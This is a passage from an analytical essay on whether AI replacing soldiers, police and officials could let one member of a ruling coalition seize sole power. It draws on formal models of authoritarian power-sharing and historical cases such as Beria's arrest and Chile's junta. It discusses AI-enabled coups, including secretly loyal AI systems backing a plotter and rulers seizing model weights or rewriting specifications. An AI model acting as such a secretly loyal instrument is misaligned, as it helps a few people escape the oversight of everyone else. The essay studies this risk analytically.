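# Would AI Erode the Mutual Dependence That Keeps Ruling Coalitions Collegial?

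## The claim, its premises and its terms

Authoritarian regimes often have a group at the top, such as a military junta, the leadership of a ruling party or the senior members of a royal family. Sometimes one person dominates the group. In other cases no member can decide everything or get rid of the rest, so the members have to bargain. One explanation is that each member commands soldiers, police, officials or followers whom the others need or fear. This explanation is the starting point for an argument that if AI systems could do those people's work, and one member could take control of the systems, that member could remove the others and rule alone.

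Suppose the army's commander, a police chief and the head of the civil service rule a country together. If the commander wants to remove the other two, he has to find officers willing to arrest them, and the police may resist. Even if the arrests succeed, somebody has to collect taxes and pay the troops next month, and the people who know how to do that answer to the head of the civil service. A takeover is possible, but risky enough that the commander will usually consult his colleagues instead. Turkey had a roughly similar ruling body after the coup of 1980. *How Dictatorships Work*, a comparative study of modern autocracies by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, describes how the high command ruled through a council of the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie.

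Now suppose AI does most of the work. Drones and armed robots hold the barracks and the streets, while software monitors the camera feeds, picks out whom to arrest, assesses taxes and pays salaries. The three rulers keep their titles. But the general no longer has to find willing officers, and the administrator's clerks can no longer stop the work by walking out, because AI has replaced most of them. The rulers' safety from one another now depends largely on whose orders the systems follow. If the general can change that by himself, he may be able to remove his colleagues the same day. If each ruler has separate systems that the others cannot alter, the three may be about as safe from one another as they were before.

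### Need and threat

A *ruling coalition* is the set of people whose joint support keeps a regime in power and who share in its decisions. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik uses the term for a dictator's allies, but it is simpler to count the leader as a member too. Under *collegial rule*, no member can decide everything or remove the others at will, though the group may have a chairman or a first among equals. *One-person rule* begins when the other members can no longer credibly threaten to remove the leader. Svolik argues that this threat is the only effective deterrent to a power-hungry leader. He makes much the same distinction between "contested" autocracy, where allies can still depose the leader, and "established" autocracy, where they cannot.

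*Defection* is a member's attempt to exclude the others and rule alone. Four members who jointly expel a fifth have not defected in this sense, and they form a smaller collegial group.

Members of a coalition are in *mutual dependence* when each needs or fears what the others control. A ruler depends on a colleague *by need* if the colleague supplies something the ruler cannot replace, such as troops or administrators, and *by threat* if the colleague can punish or depose him.

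A ruler neither needs nor fears a minister whom he appointed, can dismiss at any time and can easily replace. The minister may still have influence if the ruler likes his advice. Machiavelli contrasted the King of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges "without endangering himself", with the Turkish sultan, whose ministers were his "slaves", and Svolik reads the passage as an early version of his own distinction. In Zambia, Kenneth Kaunda alone chose the executive committee of the ruling party until 1967. Geddes and colleagues conclude that leaders whom the dictator picks cannot limit what he decides, so a cabinet full of officials is poor evidence of collegial rule. AI would not erode mutual dependence in such a government, because the ruler does not depend on his ministers to begin with.

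An engineer who alone can keep the power grid running is harder for a ruler to dismiss. But the engineer has no force of his own, so the ruler can post guards at his door as easily as pay him well, and even a well-paid engineer may have no say in government. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) make this point about bargains in general in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, a review of the research. They count handing out spoils as sharing power only if the deal also ensures that the ruler would suffer for breaking it. Public-sector jobs in the oil states of the Arabian Peninsula fail this test because they give the citizens who hold them no means of enforcing the bargain. A strike by the engineer would punish the ruler in a way, but it would only withdraw what the engineer supplies, and the ruler could replace that if he had a substitute.

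By contrast, the ruler wants nothing from a rival warlord and would be glad to see him vanish. The warlord has a seat in the government because he has a militia, and leaving him out would mean war.

Most of the powerful members of real coalitions are both useful and dangerous. An army that can put down a rebellion can also depose the government, so some rulers have accepted a weaker army to be safer from it. Tunisia's President Ben Ali, in Svolik's example, kept his small and underequipped. These rulers had reason to fear their own allies. Of the authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, Svolik could establish how 303 fell, and regime insiders removed 205 of those.

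AI affects need and threat differently. It can end a ruler's need for someone by doing that person's work. Once software runs the grid, the engineer loses his leverage without a fight. Substitution does not remove the threat from the warlord, whose militia stays armed however many robots the ruler owns, until the robots defeat it or somebody gets it to disarm. The general in the opening example is both needed and feared. When robots can do the army's work, his colleagues can stop recruiting and paying his soldiers, and the threat will shrink after the need has gone. Until then, he has a reason to use the soldiers before he loses them. So an argument that AI could replace a ruler's armed supporters does not by itself show that the ruler would be free of them.

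### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Past ruling groups stayed collegial mainly because their members commanded people whom the others needed or feared.
2. AI systems could do those people's work.
3. Control of the systems would be centralized enough for one member to take it.
4. That member would gain by excluding the rest, and they could not stop him in time.
5. Nothing else would hold the group together.

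The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. The premises are probably not independent, so this figure is not an estimate, but it illustrates how an argument can be plausible at every step and still more likely wrong than right. Even if a premise is false, collegial rule could still collapse for reasons unrelated to AI, as it often has.

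Geddes and colleagues describe how the first premise works in military regimes. Many officers have arms and men under their command, so they can credibly threaten to oust a dictator who does not consult them. They must also be able to promise him their support if he does. In a factionalized army they cannot, because junior officers may launch their own coup, and the dictator then has less reason to listen. Commanding people therefore helps a member only if those people reliably obey. The most disputable word in the premise is "mainly". If shared beliefs or party rules were the main thing keeping the group collegial, AI could replace every soldier and the group might stay as it was.

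The second premise concerns what AI might become able to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their institutions, notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus, and considers what happens if AI takes over such roles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), on the consequences of very fast AI progress, lists loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies among the mechanisms that could concentrate power. These observations don't establish how much of the work AI could take over, or when.

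Five terms help describe what taking control of an AI system would mean. A trained model consists of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. *Compute* is the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI systems. A *specification* is the document that states how a model should behave and whose instructions take priority. *Alignment* is the task of getting a system to pursue the goals that somebody, possibly a single person, intends for it. An AI system has a *singular loyalty* if it obeys one person over the law or the institution it serves.

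The third premise could therefore come true in several ways. The general might copy the weights, occupy the data center, or order a technician to rewrite the line of the specification about whose orders come first. Or the specification might have no rule for disagreements among the three rulers, which would leave the outcome to whatever the systems happened to learn in training. His colleagues could hold a veto at each of these points.

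The fourth premise contains two claims, one about motive and one about timing. On timing, a plotter may need less support than it seems. In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, who studies the use of AI in coups, explains how a minority of an army can win if the rest believe that the coup has already succeeded and stand aside. He expects that 10% of AI systems would also be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A plotter's chances therefore depend a good deal on what the remaining systems do when their instructions conflict.

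A member capable of taking over may have little to gain from doing so formally. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario in which AI executives sit on a council that directs the country's AI development. By 2035 they are strong enough to seize the council outright "but they don't need to", because their AI systems already steer its decisions. The council still isn't collegial, since its other members are in the minister's position and keep their seats only because the executives let them.

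The fifth premise is that nothing else would keep rulers together, including belief, habit, party rules, a common enemy, or any new arrangement they might devise, perhaps with the help of AI. It is the easiest of the five to refute, since one counterexample is enough. But some of these ties may depend on force. Svolik argues that power-sharing institutions break down without a credible threat of force behind them. If he is right, some apparent alternatives to mutual dependence would disappear along with it.

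### What "less stable" means

People who call a ruling group unstable may mean that it is likely to shrink to a single ruler, that the regime is likely to fall, or that its policy is erratic. The claim about AI concerns the first. The other two can vary independently of it. For example, a regime can survive after it stops being collegial.

Geddes and colleagues define a regime as a period in which the same group, though not necessarily the same individuals, controls the government under the same basic rules. By this definition, China under the Communist Party is one regime with several leaders. Yet collegiality among those leaders weakened and then returned while the party stayed in power. Svolik cites historians who say that Mao "listened to interests within the system" before 1958 but later overrode them. He also describes how institutions of collective leadership later governed the tenures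 of Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao.

The end of collegial rule may make the surviving ruler safer. According to Svolik, established autocrats tend to have long tenures because they have eliminated the threat from their own circle. Their rule usually ends in other ways. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A regime's long life is therefore not evidence that it is collegial.

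Some cases of a narrowing coalition appear as regime change in statistics on regime survival, and others do not appear at all. When Paul Biya became president of Cameroon, for example, he took power from the broader coalition he had inherited and concentrated it in his own small ethnic group. Geddes and colleagues code the result as a new regime because the social base of the ruling group had changed.

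### What the published work asks

Most writing on AI and the concentration of power is about whether a small group could seize power over everybody else. That is the main question in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which also briefly mentions that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the governance of AI systems that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use such a system for their own ends. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts "a single actor or small group of actors" into one category.

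This makes sense for the people outside the group, who lose their say either way, but it leaves open whether the group would last. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, separates the two cases to some extent. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, its team members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself does not take over, and higher if a cabal counts. They do not say there how long a cabal would last. A reader who commented on the scenario asked for a sequel about a power struggle inside the oversight committee that controls AI in one of the project's earlier stories. An interview posted by Zershaaneh Qureshi comes closer to the subject when it mentions power struggles between factions in organizations with large AI workforces, but only as one possibility among several.

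One reason to care whether there is one ruler or several is that a single dictator might be idiosyncratic, or never reflect on his moral views, and most of the value of the future could be lost as a result. *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, a forum post that introduced the 80,000 Hours profile, mentions this argument. The post also lists questions its author would like to understand better, but relations inside the ruling group are not among them. That may only be because few people have looked. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer who do so full time.

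## How the threat of removal makes rulers share power

Political scientists have formalized the first premise in models of how members of a ruling group keep one another in check. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Svolik (2009) modeled a dictator who can use his position to take power from his allies, and allies who can threaten a coup to deter him. In the same model, the dictator sometimes escapes this threat and ends up ruling alone, without help from new technology.

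### A bargain that nobody enforces

Unlike two companies that sign a contract, a dictator and his allies cannot take each other to court, because a court with the power to punish the dictator would be a rival to the whole group. Boix and Svolik point out in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that the agreement to share power is the only source of authority in such a state. It lasts only while the people who made it have a reason to keep it.

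The leader has many chances to break the agreement to share power. He may see the accounts first and make appointments between meetings. If he puts a friend in charge of a police department, his colleagues may hear about it late, and even then they may not know whether he is building a following or filling a vacancy. According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, a review of the field by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), the dictator in the 2009 model can gain at his supporters' expense because they see his actions imperfectly and nobody can make binding promises.

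When a ruler cheats his allies, they can only try to remove him or put up with it. If they try and fail, they will probably lose their offices and perhaps their lives, so it can be rational for them to let some cheating pass.

### When a revolt is worth the risk

Suppose an ally's place in the coalition is worth 10 to him while the leader shares power as agreed, but only 6 after the leader takes over part of what the ally commands. If the ally revolts and wins, he gets back to 10. If he loses, he has 0. With a chance of success *p*, a revolt is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better than accepting the loss only if *p* is above 0.6.

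If the chance is 0.7, a leader who makes this calculation will leave the ally alone. Now suppose the leader acquires a guard force of armed robots and the chance falls to 0.5. The ally keeps his title and the council still meets under the same rules, but the leader can take what he wants and expect no revolt. A human guard regiment recruited from the leader's home village might have the same effect, as might a good wiretap on the barracks. In this model, AI is one of several things that can change *p*, and it could also raise *p* if the allies had more of it than the leader.

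The ally's protection shrinks gradually as a revolt becomes less likely to succeed. If the chance of success is *p*, the ally can defend a place worth roughly 10*p*. At 0.5, the leader can cut the ally's place to 5, but cutting it to 3 would be unwise, because an ally with only 3 left to lose will revolt at any chance above 0.3. A leader whose guards are good but not perfect therefore has a reason to keep his colleagues comfortable, and he can take everything only when their chance is close to zero.

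The ally's choice also depends on the other numbers. If failure meant a pleasant exile worth 4, rather than 0, he would revolt at any chance of success above one in three. The 10 for a successful revolt may also be too high. Gehlbach and colleagues describe "selectorate theory", in which a challenger cannot promise which of his helpers he will keep once he has won. If a victorious rebel had only an even chance of keeping his place, victory would be worth 5 to him, and he would not join even a revolt that was certain to succeed. If AI reduced the number of supporters a regime needed, the regime would have fewer places to offer, so allies might stay loyal to a leader they could beat.

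### How small steps add up

Doubt about what the leader is doing makes a revolt harder to justify. Suppose the ally thinks the police appointment was equally likely to be a power grab or routine. Staying loyal is worth 6 if it was a power grab and 10 if it was routine, or 8 on average, so revolting is better only if its chance of success is above 0.8. If that chance were 0.7, the threat of revolt would deter the leader from an obvious power grab but not from an ambiguous one like this.

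The ruler can also seize power in steps. In the same illustration, suppose a revolt starts with a 0.8 chance of success, and that each time the allies tolerate a step, they lose 1 in value and their chance falls by 0.1 from then on.

| Step | Ally's place if he accepts the step | Chance a revolt needs | Chance it has when he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
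| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

After four steps, the ally has lost as much as in the original grab. If the leader had taken it all at once, a revolt would have had a 0.8 chance of success, and the ally would have needed only 0.6 to make revolt worthwhile. Because the leader takes it in parts, revolt is never worthwhile. This result depends on each step reducing the next revolt's chance of success. If the chance had stayed at 0.8, the ally would have revolted at the third step.

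An ally who saw where this was going would revolt at the start, since 0.8 × 10 = 8 is better than ending up with 6. So the slide can happen only if the allies misjudge how far the leader will go, are unsure that he is taking anything, or each hope that someone else will bear the risk of stopping him. These failings are common, but not every ambitious leader will benefit from them. This fits Svolik's conclusion that a little uncertainty about whether a revolt would succeed is enough to weaken the deterrent, so a leader who begins as first among equals can sometimes get away with several power grabs in a row and become invincible, though most leaders should fail.

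This path leads from contested autocracy to established autocracy. The main example in Svolik's (2012) chapter on the subject, *And Then There Was One!*, is Stalin, who began as a minor associate of better-known revolutionaries and gradually defeated his rivals in the leadership.

Stalin's rise took years, and each step gave his colleagues another chance to react. AI might shorten such a rise. If one set of systems ran the police, the army and the payroll, a leader who gained control of it would take in one step what Stalin took in many. His allies would find it hard to mistake that step for a routine appointment. But by the time they could act, it might already have reduced their chance of removing him, and recognizing the step would then not help them.

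### What councils and parties can do

Most dictatorships have had some formal body that might restrain the leader. Boix and Svolik report that from 1950 to 1990, between 80 and 90% of dictatorships had at least one political party, and the share with a legislature fell below 60% only in the mid-1970s. If the leader's colleagues can control him only by threatening a revolt, it isn't obvious how these bodies help restrain him.

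Boix and Svolik's model adds unequal information. The ruler promises his allies a share of the state's income, but only he sees the accounts. In a crisis there is no income to share, and when he says the money has run out, the allies cannot tell whether he has stolen it. To deter theft, they have to threaten to rebel whenever they go unpaid, so they may bring down an honest ruler in a bad year. A council that reviews the budget lets them rebel only when he has cheated. Both sides gain from this, including the ruler, who no longer risks being overthrown in every crisis.

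The police appointment works the same way. An ally who is unsure what it means revolts only if the chance of success is above 0.8. If the leader has to explain his appointments to a council, and the ally learns that this one was a power grab, a chance of 0.6 is enough for him to revolt. So if the actual chance is 0.7, the leader cheats without a council but not with one. The council doesn't deter him if the chance is only 0.5, because the ally won't revolt even when he is certain he has been cheated.

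Boix and Svolik derive how patient a ruler must be to keep his side of the bargain. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the allies receive 40% of income in a good year, one year in five is a crisis, and a rebellion would succeed half the time. The formulas then imply that the ruler shares if he values next year's benefits at about 63% or more of this year's with a council, or 67% without one. If two years in five are crises, these thresholds rise to 69% and 80%. The gap widens because secrecy does more harm when honest shortfalls are common. If crises occur one year in five but a rebellion would succeed only 10% of the time, the thresholds are 89% and 91%. The council still helps slightly, but only a very patient ruler would share in either case.

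A rebellion's chance of success depends partly on how many of the ruler's allies have to defect. In the model, the ruler needs a certain share of all the power in the country to govern, say 60%. If he controls 20% himself, he recruits allies who control another 40%, leaving 40% outside the government. A rival coalition also needs 60%, so it must win over 20 points from the ruler's allies, which is half of their power. If the ruler controls 30%, he needs allies with only 30%, and the same 20 points are two thirds of their power. If he controls 40%, every ally would have to defect. In general, the fraction is (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ), where κ is the share needed to govern and λ is the ruler's own share.

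An ally deciding whether to join a challenger cannot be sure how many others will, so he weighs what the challenger seems to offer against what he risks. Staying loyal is also risky, because he gets nothing if the ruler falls. Boix and Svolik show that he joins if the offer seems to exceed the sum of his present reward and the punishment for failure, multiplied by the fraction of allies who must defect. With a reward of 6 and a punishment of 4, the offer must exceed 5 if half the allies must defect, and about 6.7 if two thirds must. Power in the model is each person's share of the total, so a ruler whose share rose by ten points because of AI would be harder to remove even if his allies kept all their soldiers, since more of them would have to defect.

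In this model, a ruler can remain insecure after power-sharing breaks down. He stops keeping his promises, and his allies stay only until a better challenger comes along, so leaders change often. Boix and Svolik see this pattern in Mexico, which had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence. A ruler can apparently be strong enough to cheat his allies but too weak to survive them for long. A moderate AI advantage might put a regime's rulers in this position, leading to a series of short-lived rulers rather than one lasting dictator.

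The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, is Boix and Svolik's best example of why the balance of power matters, because its formal rules changed little while the balance changed a great deal. Until the purges of 1936–38, the Politburo discussed and settled the main questions and generally followed its rules. After the purges, its members could no longer unseat Stalin. The rules remained on paper, but he made the decisions with four to eight others, whom he picked himself and often summoned late at night. During the Second World War, his associates regained some autonomy because running the war required it, and he attacked them personally once it was over. In the early 1950s, when Stalin was in poor health and often away from Moscow, the others met without him about 40 times a year, with agendas and fixed responsibilities. Collective leadership returned after he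 died.

This is good evidence that rules alone did not restrain Stalin. The evidence that the Politburo helped its members while the balance was still even is weaker. It was working as a collective body during the years when he gathered the power to ignore it, so the information it gave its members either came too late or was not enough. The meetings of the early 1950s may also show only that officials meet when their leader is absent. Boix and Svolik also have statistical evidence. They use the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as signs of a shift in the balance between ruler and allies, and find that both affect whether legislatures exist in the way their theory predicts. But these are indirect measures of that balance, compared with knowing how many troops each member of a junta could call out.

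Some scholars think that institutions work mainly by coordinating people's expectations. Boix and Svolik doubt this because the stakes of a rebellion are so high. Gehlbach and colleagues present a simple version of a coordination model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which two notables defend a leader against challengers. The leader is certain to survive if both help, certain to fall if neither does, and has some chance of surviving if only one does. The notables can punish him only by withholding help, so he depends on them because he needs their defense, not because they might attack him. A council lets each notable see whether the leader has paid the other. Without a council, he can cheat one and rely on the other's help.

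In Myerson's model too, the council solves the problem only for leaders of middling strength. A weak leader pays both notables anyway, because he cannot risk losing either. If one notable's help is nearly enough to save the leader, each is better off helping no matter what the leader has done to the other, so the threat to withhold help is empty. AI that did part of the notables' work would push a leader toward needing only one of them, without his having to defeat anyone. A council therefore works only if its members have some power over the leader, but they don't need to be able to stage a coup. It is enough that they can refuse to work and that their refusal would hurt him.

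### When sharing power creates the danger

An ally's strength supports collegial rule by deterring the leader, but an ally strong enough to punish a cheating leader may also be strong enough to overthrow an honest one. Earlier models mostly treated power-sharing as a way for the ruler to make his promises believable. In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) adds that a real share of power usually comes with troops, territory or a ministry, and that these raise the recipient's chance of winning a revolt.

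Chad is one of his examples. In 1979, the three main warring parties agreed to divide the presidency, the vice presidency and the defense ministry among themselves and to merge their forces. Before the merger, the defense minister used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won. The arrangement collapsed even though each party had the kind of independent strength that should have made it risky to exclude.

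A ruler who foresees something like this may refuse to share power at all. Suppose, again only for illustration, that control of the country is worth 20 and a fight would cost the ruler 2. If the opposition revolts today, it has a 30% chance of winning, so the ruler can expect 70% of 20 minus 2, which is 12. If he first hands over the defense ministry, the opposition's chance rises to 60%. It would then demand at least the 12 it could expect from a revolt, leaving the ruler at most 8, so he prefers to fight now. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave the opposition 7 and the ruler 13, since the opposition can expect only 6 from fighting today. But the opposition cannot credibly promise to settle for 7 once it has the ministry. This differs from the usual account, in which the ruler is the one who cannot make a credible promise.

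Paine finds a further danger even when the ruler is willing to share power. An opposition that expects a good offer later may accept small concessions in the meantime, which may tempt the ruler to delay the offer. In his model, neither side can be sure what the other will do, and the opposition sometimes revolts.

Giving a partner his own troops can also keep the peace, because he can defend his position if the ruler tries to take it back. Whether it does depends on how useful the troops are for attack as well as defense. The defense minister's troops in Chad were useful for both. A provincial governor whose militia can hold the mountain passes but could never reach the capital is well protected and poses little danger to the ruler.

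Paine models a ruler deciding whether to let an opposition in, so his model describes how a coalition forms more directly than how it decays. Some of his historical material still fits the argument about AI closely. Medieval European kings had conquered more land than they could govern and had little money to pay officials, so they gave land to their supporters. The grants became hereditary, and the nobles became military powers in their own right. For centuries the French kings were weaker than their strongest duchies. In the terms of the previous section, dependence by need had turned into dependence by threat. A king with a cheap substitute for the nobles' services might never have created that threat. A ruler with capable AI could likewise avoid creating one in the next generation of generals and governors, even if he can do nothing yet about the present one.

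Paine also cites research finding that members of African ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups and succeed at them more often than members of groups without such posts. Access to the central government probably explains some of this. But rulers may also give posts to the groups that were already the most dangerous, which would produce the same pattern even if the posts made no difference.

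Mutual dependence therefore means that a coalition loses something when it removes a member, but it also gives each member the means to remove the others. If AI replaced all the members' troops at once, it would weaken both effects, and a coalition like Chad's might even become safer. The argument that AI would erode collegial rule holds only if one member gains control of the AI that replaces the troops while the rest lose their protection.

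### How often collegial rule has failed without AI

Svolik's count of nonconstitutional exits from 1946 to 2008 at least shows that the allies' threat is often real. Of the 316 cases, he could classify 303, which break down as follows.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
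| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the figure includes Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in 1964. The count excludes natural deaths, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body, so it does not mean that two thirds of all dictators fell to their allies. Gehlbach and colleagues cite a separate but easily confused finding from Svolik's book. About two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence.

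The 205 removals do not measure how well the threat restrains leaders, because in the models a perfectly effective threat would never have to be carried out and so would not appear in the data. The count also excludes failed revolts, so it cannot be used to estimate *p*. When a dictator's allies are quiet, their threat may be working, or they may no longer be able to threaten him.

To tell these apart, researchers have tried to measure the leader's personal power directly. Geddes, Wright and Frantz built an index of personalization for *How Dictatorships Work*. For each year of a regime, a statistical model combines eight indicators into one score, much as an exam estimates ability from answers to separate questions. The indicators include whether the dictator personally controls the security services, has created an armed force loyal to himself, chooses the members of the party's executive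 committee, and controls appointments to high office. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* applies the same approach to dozens of features of dictatorships and finds three dimensions that change over time: party dominance, military rule and personalism. Older classifications put a whole regime into one category, which hides a leader's gradual gain in power.

The index is less useful for testing whether control of armed men keeps rulers collegial. It includes a leader's control of the security forces, so the supposed cause is already part of the measured effect. The index might also miss a takeover through AI. A leader who quietly gained control of the AI systems would not need to purge officers or found a new militia, so his score could stay low even as he stopped depending on his colleagues.

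Personalist regimes made up 23% of all autocracies in 1988 and 40% in 2010, when the data end, according to an article excerpted on the website of the think tank CNAS (2021). These figures are shares of regimes classified as personalist, not averages of the index. The authors believed that the rise had continued. The kind of AI the argument concerns did not exist between 1988 and 2010, so something else drove the increase in those years.

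The share of autocracies that are personalist could have risen for reasons other than collegial groups collapsing into one-person rule. Many communist party regimes ended around 1990, which by itself would have increased the proportion of personalist regimes among the remaining autocracies. Some regimes were also personalist from the start. Definitions vary as well. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a study of economic growth, uses six measures of personalism and describes personalist rule as the concentration of power "in an individual or small elite". By that description, a tightly knit junta of three could count as personalist, which would obscure the difference between three rulers and one that matters here.

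The 40% also seems to conflict with Svolik's claim that few leaders become invincible, but both could be right because invincible leaders stay in power for a long time. If one dictator in ten becomes invincible and rules for 30 years, while the other nine last 4 years each, then about 45% of the dictators in office in an average year will be invincible. The share of autocracies under one-person rule at a given time can therefore be several times the share of leaders who achieve it.

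None of these sources gives the yearly chance that a collegial group turns into one-person rule, which is the baseline needed for the argument about AI. They do describe cases, and China is the most instructive because Svolik used it in 2012 as his example of success. He explained that collective leadership had worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because each led one of two evenly balanced coalitions, whereas Mao and Deng Xiaoping had followings that nobody could match. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that the government has since eliminated the restrictions on the paramount leader's power. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part I* reports research that traces the change to the people who had checked Hu. By the time Xi Jinping succeeded Hu in 2012, they were old and often retired, which left Xi room to consolidate his position. On this account, his purges were a result of his power rather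 than its source. If so, a system that had lasted more than three decades broke down partly because the men who could enforce it had grown old.

Leaders can also weaken the threat of removal on purpose. *Institutions as Signals* describes dictators who enlarge their ruling coalition with people whom plotters would find hard to approach. If five of a dictator's ten supporters are plotting against him, one more defection may be enough to remove him. Once he has added several strangers to the group, the plotters need more recruits, and some of them will be riskier to approach. A larger coalition may therefore be less able to act against its leader, even though it looks more collegial.

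Studying collegial rule through its famous successes can mislead. Suppose each collegial group had the same 5% chance each year of falling under one member's control. Out of 100 groups, about 36 would still be collegial after 20 years and about 8 after 50. Historians would naturally write about those 8, and could credit their survival to their councils, customs or balance of armed factions, even though all 8 were simply lucky. The groups that broke up within a few years may have had the same councils and balance of arms, as Chad's did in 1979.

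## Members with their own troops, police and officials: historical cases

This section covers four cases in which members of a ruling group had their own soldiers, police or officials: the arrest of Stalin's police chief in 1953, the Chilean junta after 1973, Sulla's march on Rome in 88 BC and Stalin's rise in the 1920s. The results were very different in each. The cases show who obeyed whom once a member of the group came under attack, which statistics on how leaders fall do not record, but they are too few to show how often armed colleagues keep one another in check.

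### Beria's police and the army

As Stalin lay dying in March 1953, his associates divided the government among themselves. These were the principal members of the Presidium, as the Communist Party then called its Politburo:

| Member | What he controlled |
|---|---|
| Georgy Malenkov | The premiership, formally the leading post |
| Lavrenty Beria | The Interior Ministry, with the political police, its troops and its files, and the nuclear weapons program |
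| Nikita Khrushchev | The party's central staff |
| Nikolai Bulganin | The Defense Ministry |
| Vyacheslav Molotov | The Foreign Ministry |
| Anastas Mikoyan | The trade ministry |
| Lazar Kaganovich | A deputy premiership |
| Kliment Voroshilov | The chairmanship of the legislature's presidium, a largely ceremonial post |

On paper, Beria had the best protection of them all. Even the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed him, as Khrushchev recalls in Time's *Khrushchev*.

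Beria did not behave much like a man about to seize power. In *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a study of leadership struggles after Stalin and Mao, Torigian describes how Beria courted his colleagues. He freed Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, suggested that the state build country houses for the leaders, and complained when Khrushchev let a day pass without telephoning. He also forbade torture and proposed other popular reforms. Torigian finds little real disagreement over policy between Beria and the other leaders, even over East Germany, which many accounts give as the reason for his fall.

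Beria's colleagues feared his police. His ministry gave him his own reports on party officials in the republics, and its archives held material that could incriminate most of the leadership. Bulganin later said that the Presidium had confiscated recordings of five of its members from Beria, who denied ordering any eavesdropping. Beria then seemed to seek control of the army as well. He threatened to have Bulganin dismissed as defense minister, and Mikoyan, who was undecided about Beria, took this very seriously. According to a CIA study, Beria had begun to restaff his own ministry with his followers but had not finished. The study also relays a story that he had moved two police divisions into Moscow for a coup. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning one, so Beria's colleagues seem to have acted because of what he was able to do.

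The plotters did not dare to dismiss Beria by a vote, because he could have ordered his guards to arrest them as soon as someone raised the subject. Malenkov later admitted that they had been "without power or means" of their own. They asked a marshal to make the arrest, and he refused. General Kirill Moskalenko agreed, and other officers joined him, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested. On June 26, the officers waited in a room beside the Presidium's meeting until Malenkov summoned them by pressing a hidden button.

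Beria's men were still guarding the Kremlin, so the officers had to hold him there until dark, according to History Today's *Lavrenti Beria Executed*. Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the guards around the building and others drove him away. Two tank divisions took up positions in Moscow, and troops surrounded the ministry's buildings. The commander of the Moscow military district, who supported Beria, was at an exercise that Zhukov had proposed to keep him away.

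The participants disagree about much of this. Khrushchev gave two versions of who ordered the arrest, and Malenkov's assistant claimed that Malenkov had forced Khrushchev and Bulganin to take part. No official transcript of the meeting has been found. But the accounts agree that army officers made the arrest, and Torigian thinks their help was necessary.

Beria's police did not fight for him. Torigian thinks they were probably reluctant to start a civil war with an army that already had him in custody. Sergei Kruglov, Beria's deputy in the police from 1939, took over the ministry, and a CIA analysis cites this as an example of how little loyalty senior Soviet officials had to one another.

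This case only partly supports the first premise. The threat of force did stop Beria from dominating the group, if he meant to, but his colleagues did not command that force as a warlord commands a militia. Although Bulganin headed the Defense Ministry, the plotters still had to ask officers for help one by one. Beria had more armed followers of his own than any other member. They made his colleagues fearful enough to arrest him, but they were not strong enough to prevent the arrest, and he was executed.

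Beria's usefulness did not save him either. He had run the nuclear program with great success, and Mikoyan wanted to put him in charge of the oil industry because he "might still be useful". At most, his colleagues' need for his talents earned him one vote for a gentler removal. Torigian also gives weight to old grudges and to resentment among senior party members whom Beria had slighted. These help explain why his colleagues wanted to remove him, but they don't explain why they called in soldiers to do it.

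Afterwards, the leaders weakened the political police. They stopped the eavesdropping on several marshals, made an army officer a deputy head of the Interior Ministry, and in 1954 moved state security to a committee, the KGB, under closer party control. The KGB was still strong enough to play a decisive part when Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964.

### Four commanders in Chile

The junta that took power in Chile on September 11, 1973, divided force more simply. General Augusto Pinochet commanded the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino the navy, General Gustavo Leigh the air force and General César Mendoza the Carabineros, the national police. In the usual account, Pinochet soon reduced the other three to a rubber stamp and ruled alone until 1990.

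Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, disputes this. He began with the usual view but changed his mind as he read the junta's records, including verbatim minutes of its meetings. Chile's army, navy and air force had always been independent of one another, so soon after the coup the commanders wanted rules for dividing power among the services. They settled these rules in 1974 and 1975, after some conflict. Pinochet got the presidency, but the junta kept the power to make laws and had to use it unanimously, so no member could rewrite the rules by himself.

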